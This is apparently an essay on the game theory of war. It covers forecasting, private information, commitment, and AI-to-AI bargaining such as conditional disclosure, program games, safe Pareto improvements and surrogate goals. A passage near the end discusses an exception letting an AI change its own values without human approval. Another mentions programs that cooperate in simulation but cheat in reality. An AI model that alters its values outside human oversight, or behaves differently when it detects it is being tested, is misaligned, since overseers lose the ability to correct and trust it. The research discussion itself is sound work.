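Better information can make a particular war more likely even if it makes war less likely on average. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows this with a model of two sides, A and B. B knows A's chance of winning, while A considers every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. A demands a share of the prize, and B either accepts or fights.

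Suppose again that war costs each side 10, or 20% of the prize in total. Each extra point A demands brings it one more point if B accepts, and adds only one percentage point to the risk of a war that wastes 20. A therefore keeps raising its demand until it reaches 90, where B has just a 20% chance of accepting and the risk of war is 80%. That is far higher than in most real disputes because A starts out knowing almost nothing. How the risk changes when A learns something matters more than its initial level.

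Before making its demand, A now receives one report about its prospects. The report could come from a skirmish, a spy, a war game or an AI forecast. The report is more likely to be good news if A is strong, but it can be wrong. Before seeing it, A considers good and bad news equally likely.

| | No report | Bad news | Good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's demand | 90 | 70 | 92 |
| Risk of war | 80% | 84% | 67% |
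| Risk of war if A still demanded 90 | 80% | 96% | 64% |

Bad news means B is probably strong, and a strong B would almost certainly refuse to give up 90. A cuts its demand to 70, but this isn't enough to bring the risk back down to 80%. After good news, A demands slightly more, but the risk falls because B is more likely to be weak and give in.

The risk of war averages about 76% across the two kinds of report, so the report makes war less likely overall, although half the time it raises the risk. Both kinds leave A less uncertain than before, so greater uncertainty doesn't explain the higher risk after bad news.

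The result depends on how costly war is. Bad news raises the risk of war only if the two sides' combined costs of fighting are less than a quarter of the prize. If those costs were 30% of the prize, the risk would be 70% without a report, 64% after bad news and 55% after good news. If they were more than three-quarters of it, good news could raise the risk instead.

Fey shows that for some costs, even a long series of reports will almost certainly leave the risk of war higher than it would be with no reports. The risk disappears only as A comes close to knowing the truth. He suggests this could help explain why studies of learning during a war, including Ramsay's, have found mixed results.

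In Fey's model, A can make only one offer and starts with almost no knowledge, so the model probably exaggerates the danger. It still suggests that some improvements in forecasting might not make every crisis safer. A very accurate forecast would nearly remove the risk in this model, but a somewhat informative one might not.

### Learning one's own strength in secret

AI could also make it easier for governments to assess their own forces, which they already do through secret exercises and weapons tests. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) shows that this can cause wars by giving one side a secret it didn't have before.

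In a numerical version of the model, B's chance of winning is somewhere between 35% and 65%, and at first neither side knows where. Each side would lose 10 by fighting. If B can't learn more, it expects war to be worth 40, so A offers 40 and B accepts. But B would reject that offer and fight if it discovered that it was stronger than average, so learning its strength is worth 3.75 to B.

If A is sure that B has learned its strength, A offers 45 to make a refusal less likely. B still fights if its chance of winning is above 55%, which happens one time in three. The better offer also reduces the value to B of learning its strength to about 1.7.

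| What learning costs B | How often B learns its strength | A's offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | 45 | 33% |
| 3 | 90% of the time | 41.6 | 40% |
| 5 | Never | 40 | 0% |

When learning costs 3, A can't settle on either 40 or 45. If A offers 40, B will pay to learn, but if A expects this and offers 45, B won't. In the only stable outcome, A offers about 41.6 and B learns most of the time, without A knowing whether it has. B learns slightly less often than when learning is cheap, but A also offers less, and the net effect is that war is more likely.

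In this example, when it costs 5 for B to learn its own strength, neither side knows it and the risk of war is zero. If AI cut that cost to 3, the risk would rise to 40%. A further cut to 1 would lower it only to 33%.

Learning can also prevent a war when the two sides are much less certain about B's strength. Suppose B's chance of winning could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. If A believes that B knows its strength, A offers only 30, because satisfying a strong B would mean conceding too much. B will refuse if it hasn't learned its strength, since it expects 40 from war, but will accept if it has learned that it is weak.

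Governments may also create uncertainty on purpose. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed in 2008 that states that arm in secret before they bargain will keep their rivals uncertain about their weapons, as Gibilisco and colleagues explain. Suppose A could predict exactly what weapons B would buy. If A expected B to arm, it would make a generous offer, and B could accept it and save money by not arming. If A expected B not to arm, it would offer little, and B could gain by arming secretly. B therefore has reason to be unpredictable. Better forecasting can't remove this uncertainty, though inspections or spying might.

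### When good advice backfires

Accurate advice from an AI can leave its user worse off, even if the AI's goal is to benefit that user. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An AI adviser has proof of which it is, and can show it to the attacker. The attacker then chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack.

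| | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defender's payoff | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Weak defender's payoff | −10 | 2 | 3 |
| Attacker's payoff if the defender is strong | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacker's payoff if the defender is weak | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Without the adviser, the attacker does best on average with a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. With the adviser, a strong defender can prove its strength and avoid any attack. The attacker then infers that a silent defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, or −3.5 on average.

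Private advice can also hurt the side that receives it. In another of their games, the attacker knows that an AI will give the defender useful information, so it chooses a different move. This lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2, even though using the advice is the defender's best response.

In both games, the defender would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing. AI systems might be able to make such commitments more credibly than governments can. The games leave out bargaining, which could let a weak defender make concessions instead of suffering a major attack. They show that accurate advice can do harm, but not how often it would.

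### Shared and private forecasts

A forecast is more likely to prevent a war if both sides see it and trust it. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, both think each has a 50% chance of winning a war over it, and war would cost each of them 10. They can agree on an equal split. Then A receives a private forecast that gives it a 75% chance of winning. A now insists on at least 65, but B will concede no more than 60.

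If B trusted the same forecast, it would concede up to 85 and the two sides could settle. But B has no more reason to believe A's account of the forecast than any other claim to be strong.

A private forecast can bring peace if it makes an overconfident government more cautious. If A and B each think they have a 65% chance of winning, they can't agree. If A then privately learns that the odds are even, it will accept 40, which makes a deal possible even though B still wants 55.

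Early and Gartzke describe satellites as "public" espionage because they remain useful even when the target knows about them. Most secrets lose their value when they come out. If a government reveals that its spies have found a gap in an enemy's defences, the enemy can close it, so the government is tempted to save the secret for an attack. An advantage that both sides can see and neither can quickly remove is more likely to lead to concessions.

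This temptation also gives governments a reason to keep good forecasts to themselves. Mattsson and colleagues describe a simple game in which two players search for treasure in one of two places. A player who alone knows where it is gets three-quarters of its value on average, but only half if the other player knows too. A government that shares a forecast may similarly lose a military advantage, although in a war, unlike in this game, both sides can gain from cooperating.

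Sharing a forecast also doesn't help much if it leaves out important secrets. Suppose a public model gives A and B even odds, but B has a hidden weapon that raises its chance of winning to 75%. B then demands 65 and A demands 40, so they can't agree. Both may trust the model's reasoning and still expect different outcomes, and a better model won't solve this unless B can safely disclose the weapon.

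### Wars that accurate forecasts would not prevent

Forecasting mainly addresses uncertainty and misperception, two of Blattman's five causes of war. It can make a commitment problem worse, because a forecast of decline may give a government a new reason for preventive war, even if its rival accepts the same forecast.

An accurate forecast also doesn't deter a leader who is spared the harm of war and gains enough from it personally, even if the country will probably lose. Suppose A has a 20% chance of winning, but its ruler expects a private benefit worth 15, such as an excuse to arrest political opponents. War is then worth 35 to the ruler, but B will concede no more than 30, so the ruler can believe the forecast and still prefer war.

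Forecasts could restrain such leaders indirectly. If legislators, generals and voters trusted a public estimate of the likely deaths, a leader might struggle to win their support for a war. Their trust would depend on who ran the forecasting system and whether it seemed politically biased. But a forecast of an easy victory could make a war more popular.

AI could help more when officials keep bad news from a leader, as in Blattman's account of Putin. The leader could question a forecasting system directly, but its answers might be no better than the information those officials gave it.

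### How well can AI forecast wars?

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus that covers a wide variety of events.

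Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores below. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Competition | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
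| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant. However, four of the ten professionals scored higher than any single AI system.

Results are similar on another benchmark, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. These are people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. In July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. Many of these questions require judgement about unusual events.

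Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that comparison. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer, because it works with superforecasters for paying clients. The paper objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. It also argues that few of the questions resemble the new geopolitical problems governments face, and that AI systems may be copying prediction-market prices.

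The concern about copying has some support. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price they saw, and 442 had done worse. The superforecasters' median hadn't reliably beaten it either, so this weakness isn't particular to AI. It matters more in a secret military crisis, where there may be no well-informed market to copy.

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ran a more direct test using the war with Iran. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave language models only the news available at each one. They asked the models 42 questions whose answers they could later check, along with broader questions about where the conflict was heading.

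The models often based their forecasts on military constraints and incentives rather than political rhetoric. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many governments and groups. At first they tended to predict rapid containment, then shifted towards predicting a longer conflict. The early forecasts were too optimistic, since the two sides were still exchanging strikes in December. But newer systems may do better, because the study used models from early 2026 and AI systems didn't match leading forecasters until that summer.

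A government deciding whether to attack needs to know what would follow if it attacked and what would follow if it didn't, not just the probability of war. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI. They are hard to check because only one of the two futures will happen.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what could change it. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI could help by examining many alternatives quickly and cheaply. That would be useful in a negotiation, where each new proposal changes what the two sides expect.

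Rivals would still have trouble judging whether a system could predict who would win a war. Suppose an AI picks the winner 70% of the time and human experts do so 60% of the time. It would take roughly 140 wars to have a good chance of showing that the AI was better, which is nearly three centuries at the historical rate of one new interstate war every two years. Governments would have to rely on the system's record of predicting more common events, and a government that disliked its forecast could argue that this record was weak evidence of how well it could predict wars.

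## Could AI systems disclose and commit in ways that states cannot?

Even perfect negotiators could not always avoid war. If one side hides its military strength and the losses from fighting are small compared with the prize, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. In that situation, even skilled AI systems would need some way to prove their strength or bind themselves to an agreement.

In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) proved that uncertainty about an opponent's strength can make it impossible for any bargaining procedure to guarantee peace, including those with a mediator or arbitrator. If state A doesn't know how strong state B is, a weak B can pretend to be strong. A procedure that never led to war would therefore have to give B enough to satisfy the strongest B, even when B is weak, and A may prefer war to giving up that much.

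Baliga and Sjöström give the exact condition that determines whether any procedure can rule out war when only B hides its strength. Suppose B would win 50% of the time if strong and 30% if weak, and A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is weak. Multiplying the 20-point gap in strength by the chance that B is weak gives 20 × 0.6 = 12. If the two sides' combined losses from fighting are less than 12% of the prize, no procedure can rule out war. If each side's losses equal 5% of the prize, the total is 10%, so some risk of war remains. If each side's losses equal 10%, the total is 20%, and a peaceful deal exists.

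With costs of 5 each, the lowest possible risk of war is 10%. These terms achieve it:

| What B claims to be | What B gets in a deal | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 0% |
| Strong | 45 | 25% |

A weak B that claimed to be strong would have a 75% chance of getting 45 and a 25% chance of a war worth 25. That averages 40, so it gains nothing by lying. B is strong 40% of the time, so the overall risk of war is 0.4 × 25% = 10%. If A could instead make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would offer 25 and accept a 40% risk of war. A good procedure can therefore prevent most of these wars, but not all.

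Even these terms need a binding agreement, because once B admits that it is weak, A expects 65 from war and only 60 from the deal. A mediator can sometimes help by withholding what it has learned, so that neither side can use it to decide whether to attack. An outside power could also offer a subsidy for peace, and 2 would be enough in this example because A and a strong B together demand 102.

AI systems could exchange offers much faster than diplomats do. In Fearon and Jin's model, faster offers would shorten a conflict if B hid only its costs of fighting, or if B hid its strength but war cost each side 10, as above. If war cost each side only 5, hidden strength could still make the conflict last for years.

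### Proving strength without exposing a weakness

The impossibility result assumes that B cannot prove how strong it is. Fey and Ramsay also assume that nothing can stop either side from choosing war. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, describes how both assumptions might fail for advanced AI systems. An AI could copy itself and let its rival inspect the copy to see what the AI knows and has committed to. Two AIs could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Governments have no close equivalent of either method.

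Proof of strength is sometimes enough to prevent war, even without a commitment. If a strong B could prove its strength without giving anything up, A could treat silence as a sign of weakness, so it would know what to offer. But this reasoning can fail if the proof takes substantial resources, if A isn't sure that B can provide it, or if providing it would reveal something else that A could exploit.

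*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which a country can't prove its strength without revealing a weakness. Country B has a weak point in one of two places, and country A doesn't know which. A sneak attack on the right place would gain A 5 and cost B 15, but an attack on the wrong place would cost A 10, so A doesn't attack. If B lets inspectors in to prove that it is strong, they will also find the weak point. War costs each side 10, and B can get 40 by fighting. After an inspection, A would offer B 40 but also launch the sneak attack, leaving B with 25, so B refuses the inspection. A then makes the low offer it would make to a B that is probably weak, and the result is war.

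DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which one side reveals its private information only if the other is bound not to exploit it. Each side chooses a rule for how it will act, and the rule can depend on the other side's rule. If the rules match, both sides disclose what they know and carry out an agreed deal. If one side chooses a different rule, the other punishes it and tells it nothing.

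Such rules can provably support any achievable outcome, including those that waste nothing, as long as each side gets at least what it could expect if it refused and the other side punished it. In the example with costs of 5 each, a strong B could get 50 and a weak B 30, with A keeping the rest. Each side would get 5 more than from war, and the 10% minimum risk would disappear.

The proof requires that neither side can fake its disclosures and that each can make binding commitments that depend on the other's commitments. Both sides must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, and they may need a source of random numbers that both trust. Even then, the theorem shows only that peace is one stable outcome. A strong B could get anything from 45 to 55, and the two sides still have to settle on the same figure.

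The simplest version works only if both sides choose exactly matching rules, which independently built AI systems probably wouldn't do. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a computer program that runs the other side's program to see whether it would disclose and cooperate, and normally cooperates only if it would. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1%, cheating gains at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game. The programs also must not be able to detect how deep in the chain of simulations they are, or a program could cooperate in simulations and cheat in reality.

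One practical obstacle is that an AI would have to show that the code it shares is the code that really controls it. Another is that sharing the code could give away secrets the AI is trying to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AIs in a sealed box, where they can read each other's code but report back only what each side's rule allows. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents.

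Modern AI systems are neural networks, and their commitments may be spread across a huge number of parameters. Systems from different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers plan for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code or commitment strategies may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard, and in 2023 they wrote that no human institution or AI system had the abilities it requires.

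A rival can't fully establish an AI's military strength by inspecting its software, because much of that strength lies in missiles, factories and power supplies. The rival can learn from a copy of the AI what the AI believes about its forces, but the AI's owner may have given it false records, so the rival would still need to inspect the forces themselves.

### Could a simulated war replace a real one?

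Two sides that trust the same forecast could replace a war with a lottery that has the same odds. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 80 to A and nothing to B, while the lottery is worth 90 to A and 10 to B, so both should prefer the lottery.

But A will lose the draw 10% of the time, and it is then supposed to end up with nothing, although it could still expect 80 from attacking. Unless something binds A to the result, it will attack or demand most of the prize. B knows this and would probably give up at least 80, so the lottery would have settled very little. A simulated war has the same weakness, because losing a simulation doesn't destroy the loser's army.

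A shared forecast is more useful when the sides can divide the prize. A 90/10 split gives each side 10 more than war would, so neither has a reason to break it. Baliga and Sjöström note that a split in proportion to strength needs no binding treaty if both sides know the balance of power and neither gains by striking first. But a fair forecast won't be enough to keep the peace if a later shift in power or a chance to attack by surprise makes war more attractive.

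Timing also matters, because both sides gain from agreeing to a lottery only while neither knows who will win it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues more generally that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty, so the parties have to make them before they learn more.

Secrets are a further problem, because A could learn about B's hidden weapon from the simulation, then withdraw and prepare a defence. Clifton's version of the lottery therefore uses conditional disclosure, in which B reveals its strength and secret technology only after A has bound itself to accept the lottery's result and not to use the secret against B.

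### Why capable AI systems might still fight

Clifton argues that there are only six reasons why rational agents can end up in a conflict that leaves every party worse off than some available alternative.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Private information that a side can't or won't disclose | B hides how strong it is |
| No way to make a binding promise | A rising power can't promise to leave its rival alone |
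| An indivisible prize and no way to draw lots | Two countries claim the same holy site |
| Both sides settle into a worse stable outcome | Two hunters could catch a stag together, but each hunts hares because it expects the other to |
| Miscoordination | Two drivers race towards each other, and each expects the other to swerve |
| Fear that a rival punishes cooperation | An AI refuses to cooperate because it suspects that its rival attacks those who do |

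Clifton considers the last cause implausible and thinks agents that can coordinate would rarely settle into a worse stable outcome. His main addition to Fearon's account is miscoordination. Two AI systems with no secrets and the ability to keep any promise could still fight because they had committed to demands that can't both be met.

He gives two reasons why even very capable systems might not solve the problems of information and commitment. The first is that an AI that stops to design a more transparent successor may fall behind its rivals, so it may put this off until it is too late. The second is that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival's workings or build a successor that both sides trust. During that period, they may be little better than people at avoiding war.

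The remaining reason is that some facts may be very hard to verify, however capable the systems are. If an AI's willingness to fight depends on a vast number of details, a rival might learn it only by simulating the AI in many situations, which would take a lot of computation. The rival might also be unable to tell whether the AI had disclosed everything. Clifton's example is a meeting between complex AI civilisations in the far future, so this concern is less immediate than the other two.

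Some promises are easier to check than an AI's reasoning. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose breach others can detect by watching what happens, without reading an AI's code. One example is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. But detecting a breach helps only if the victim or someone else can still respond, which may not be possible after a decisive surprise attack.

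### How commitment can encourage threats

Binding commitments can also make conflict worse, because an AI can use them to make credible threats. Suppose B threatens to destroy something worth 50 to A unless A pays 20, and carrying out the threat would cost B 10. If B can't bind itself, A expects B to back down and refuses to pay, so B has no reason to make the threat.

Now suppose B can bind itself, and 80% of its targets pay. Each threat earns B an average of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14, so B makes many threats. But the other 20% of targets refuse, and B then carries out its threat, which destroys 60 in total. The average loss is 12 per threat, compared with none when B could not commit.

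Targets can also commit. If more than two-thirds of them bound themselves to refuse, these threats would no longer be worth making. The effect of better commitment therefore depends on who can commit and who does so first. Clifton warns that a partial improvement could increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate the problems of information and trust.

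### Spite and other preferences that favour conflict

An AI might also fight because it minds the losses less than a human government would. A spiteful AI values harm to its rival, which partly makes up for the harm it suffers.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war over 100 points, and fighting would take 10 points from each. A would normally accept as little as 40 points to avoid war. If A values each point B loses at half a point of its own, it will insist on about 47. If it values the two equally, it will insist on 50. If A cared only about hurting B, it would demand 60, the most that B will concede. When both sides value their rival's losses as much as their own gains, an even split is the only settlement both will accept.

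An AI could cause similar problems if it would rather punish a rival forever than accept any deal except the one it prefers. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder ones still narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make every other cause of conflict more dangerous. A taste for risk can have the same effects.

AI systems could acquire these preferences by accident. If developers keep whichever system scores highest relative to its opponents, a system can succeed by lowering its opponents' scores as well as by raising its own. An AI that learns from human behaviour might also copy biases that lead people into fights they later regret. Developers can therefore reduce this risk by changing how they train AI systems, even if they make no progress on disclosure or treaties.

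### When two demands clash

Incompatible commitments are binding demands that cannot both be met. Baliga and Sjöström quote an example from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict as a form of bargaining. Two people haggle by post, and each can make an offer final by signing a letter. If each signs before receiving the other's letter, both are bound to offers that rule out a sale.

States have made similar mistakes. In the 1750s, Britain and France both sent expeditions and built forts to claim the Ohio River Valley. According to a historian whom Baliga and Sjöström cite, neither government wanted war. But their forces clashed after local commanders acted unexpectedly, and neither side could back down.

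A clash like this can result from a reasonable gamble. Suppose A and B would normally divide 100 equally, but each can first bind itself to accept no less than 55. Neither can see what the other has done until it is too late. War would again reduce each side's payoff by 10, and each would have an even chance of winning.

| | B stays flexible | B demands 55 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 45, B gets 55 |
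| **A demands 55** | A gets 55, B gets 45 | War, worth 40 to each |

Each side would like to be the only one that commits. If they reason alike, each commits half the time and expects 47.5 whether or not it commits. The risk of war is then 25%, even though neither side has secrets about its strength and both would keep their promises. Baliga and Sjöström describe a more general model in which, if a side loses little enough by attempting to commit, the only equilibrium includes some risk of war.

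*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) extends this idea to AI systems that can commit in more complicated ways. Before they bargain, each AI can restrict what it will later do, learn about its rival's commitments, or spend time preparing. It eventually commits to a program that will bargain for it. Once both AIs know which program the other has chosen, the programs state their demands and what they will do if those demands clash.

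For example, A's program might demand the whole resource if it can prove that B's program would give in, and otherwise demand at least 50%. If B's program will not accept less than 70%, the demands add up to 120%. Each program then carries out its fallback, which could be to leave the resource alone or to start a war.

If A tried to avoid this by instructing its program to back down whenever the demands clash, B could demand more without risking a war. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives this as a reason why two AIs might each lock in a demand for 60% even though both could have made their demands conditional. An AI might also refuse to learn about its rival's commitments, to show that the rival can't gain by committing first. If both do this, they are more likely to discover the clash too late.

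In the model, all commitments are credible and neither side has private information, so it shows how conflict could persist even if AI systems had solved both problems. Unlike in the calculation above, the two sides may misjudge each other's strategies, so the model gives no particular probability of war. It leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers, both of which could make AI systems more cautious.

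### Making a clash less destructive

Even if AI systems can't always avoid clashing demands, they might agree to limit the damage. One way would be a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would have done without it. They could make such a change without agreeing on what a fair deal would be.

One form is a renegotiation clause. Each AI makes the same demand it would make without the clause, but if the demands clash and the other side has a matching clause, both AIs replace the planned conflict with something less harmful. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands 50%, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With the clauses, both AIs would still try to seize control by force, but B wouldn't use the device. In other cases, the AIs could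 agree to honour the result of a simulated war.

The main objection is that making a clash less harmful may encourage bolder demands. In the game above, suppose a clause replaces war with a fair lottery worth 50 to each side. Each AI will now always demand 55, because that gets it 50 instead of 45 if the other also demands 55, and 55 instead of 50 if the other doesn't. If the clause always works, each gets 50 on average, which is better than before. But if the clause fails 30% of the time, leading to war, each AI still does better by demanding 55, so the risk of war rises from 25% to 30%.

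DiGiovanni therefore looks for conditions under which an AI's demands stay the same. One is that the rival's acceptance of the clause doesn't lead the AI to demand more. A stricter one is that the AI demands only what it would have demanded had it known from the start that its rival would refuse the clause. An AI that demands 60% from every rival would meet the first condition, but it would fail the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a clause. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

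The two sides may also disagree about what should replace the war. One might want a coin toss and the other a simulation it expects to win. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the programs return to their original plans if their proposals don't match, so the bargaining problem can reappear.

The same paper offers a partial solution. According to DiGiovanni, it shows that under certain assumptions both sides will accept a replacement that leaves neither worse off than if it had given in to the other's demand. If A demands 50 and B demands 70, A would get at least 30 and B at least 50, even if the war would have destroyed everything. But each side must be able to check how the other's program would have behaved in other circumstances. Each must also believe that offering the clause won't make a rival who rejects it bargain harder.

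A surrogate goal redirects threats towards something harmless. In the earlier example, B threatened to destroy something worth 50 to A. Suppose A hands its decisions to a successor that is as keen to prevent a harmless event, such as a computer simulation of clouds, as it is to prevent that destruction. If running the simulation would cost B 9, compared with 10 for carrying out the original threat, B will threaten to run the simulation instead. If 80% of targets still pay, B earns slightly more than before. If the successor refuses, A loses nothing it originally cared about, and the average combined loss per threat falls from 12 to 1.8.

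This works only if B believes the successor will give in as readily as A would have. Otherwise B will go back to the original threat. It may also matter who decides how to bargain. If A sets its demands after arranging for the threats to become harmless, it can safely bargain more aggressively, which gives B less reason to cooperate. A successor that really wants to avoid the harmless event has more reason to be careful.

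Safety rules could also be an obstacle. A developer might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval, which would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when no human was available. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for that case, but the exception could be dangerous if an AI misjudged which changes it covered.

### Replacing the whole game

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) propose keeping the parties' incentives the same while improving the results. They use the game Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can dare or swerve. In their version, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second driver 0. The second driver would never concede, because swerving is always better for them.

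Before playing, the drivers make a binding agreement. Each will write down "dare" or "swerve", and both will then carry out the plan the agreement sets for that pair of answers.

| What the drivers choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

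If both write "dare", a random draw makes them crash five times in twelve and otherwise swerve. For the other answers, the second driver concedes and the first hands over part of the 8. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the choices compare just as they did before. If the drivers choose as they would have in the original game, neither can end up worse off. The main assumption is that they would choose the same way, which isn't certain when a crash has become so much less harmful.

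When the parties can only agree on what to do and destroy some of their own gains, the method fails if the original game has two different outcomes that waste nothing. Neither outcome can get better for one side without getting worse for the other, so the payoffs from both must stay the same. Because the new payoffs must follow a straight-line rule like the one above, all the other payoffs must then stay the same too. The game in which A and B can each demand 55 has this problem, because every peaceful split already uses the whole 100.

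Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider can make an improvement possible in almost any game where the total payoff isn't fixed. In the 55 game, A and B could commit never to fight and make a bet with an outsider on whether their demands would clash.

| What happens | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the bet | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand 55 | 40, 40 | 42.5, 42.5 | Receives 15 |
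| Only A demands 55 | 55, 45 | 57.5, 47.5 | Pays 5 |
| Only B demands 55 | 45, 55 | 47.5, 57.5 | Pays 5 |
| Neither demands 55 | 50, 50 | 52.5, 52.5 | Pays 5 |

Every payoff rises by 2.5, so A and B have the same reasons to demand 55 as before. They never fight, and the outsider breaks even if their demands clash 25% of the time. A clash still leaves A and B with much less than a peaceful split, so the bet doesn't encourage bolder demands, as a renegotiation clause can.

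The outsider would need a good forecast of how often the demands will clash, and enough money to cover a bet on something as valuable as a territory. Someone would also have to enforce the contract, because after a clash A and B could both do better by refusing to pay the outsider and dividing the whole 100 between themselves.

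## Could the race for advanced AI cause wars between states?

A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it helpless may prefer to fight before that happens. Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, bases this argument on Fearon's two mechanisms, private information and commitment problems. The first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that no other country or coalition could constrain it. Nobody could then punish it for breaking its promises, so a rival that foresaw this might attack first.

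This is the power-shift problem described earlier, with AI causing the shift. Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining such an advantage. He thinks the rival would much rather let the leading country build superintelligence than risk a nuclear war, if that country could guarantee that it would leave others alone and share its new wealth.

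### What rivals can see from outside

Private information adds to the danger. Satellite images help analysts estimate how much computing power a data centre has, but they don't show which algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting AI is. Delaney expects AI capabilities to become harder to judge as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer.

AI's military uses are also hard to tell apart from its civilian ones. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that a network of drones built to monitor crops could, with small changes, scout a battlefield or attack targets. Their essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND. In another of the essays, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AI matches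 human abilities, when governments can easily misjudge each other's progress. She thinks faster development could be safer if rivals could observe it.

Spying can give a state some of the information it lacks about a rival's AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that American AI projects probably aren't secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress. Stolen or published research can also help the state that is behind catch up, which makes the shift in power smaller. But Delaney warns that a government may become more alarmed as it learns more about a rival's AI.

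### How large and how fast would the shift be?

RAND's main study of the question is Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

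Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 430* that the risk of one state attacking another over AGI depends on how leaders expect power to shift, whether they think an attack would prevent the shift, what losses they expect from attacking, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the first country to build AGI to keep its lead.

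Burdette and Demelash also found that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Delaney worries mainly about an attack by the country that is behind, but a country with a monopoly also faces a decline if its rival catches up. The country with the monopoly would know from experience what AGI was worth, and its new weapons might let it attack with fewer losses.

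There are good reasons to expect power to shift more slowly than Delaney fears. Fearon's essay in the RAND collection notes that even a brilliant weapon design has to go through manufacturing, military exercises and thousands of small decisions before it changes who would win a war. Vaynman and Volpe expect any lead to be short and governments to be unsure how long it will last. One reader who commented on Delaney's article put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%. Another expected rivals to see AI as a mostly harmless commercial product whose military uses grow gradually, as those of computers did. If power shifts in small steps, two countries may be able to adjust their bargain after each one.

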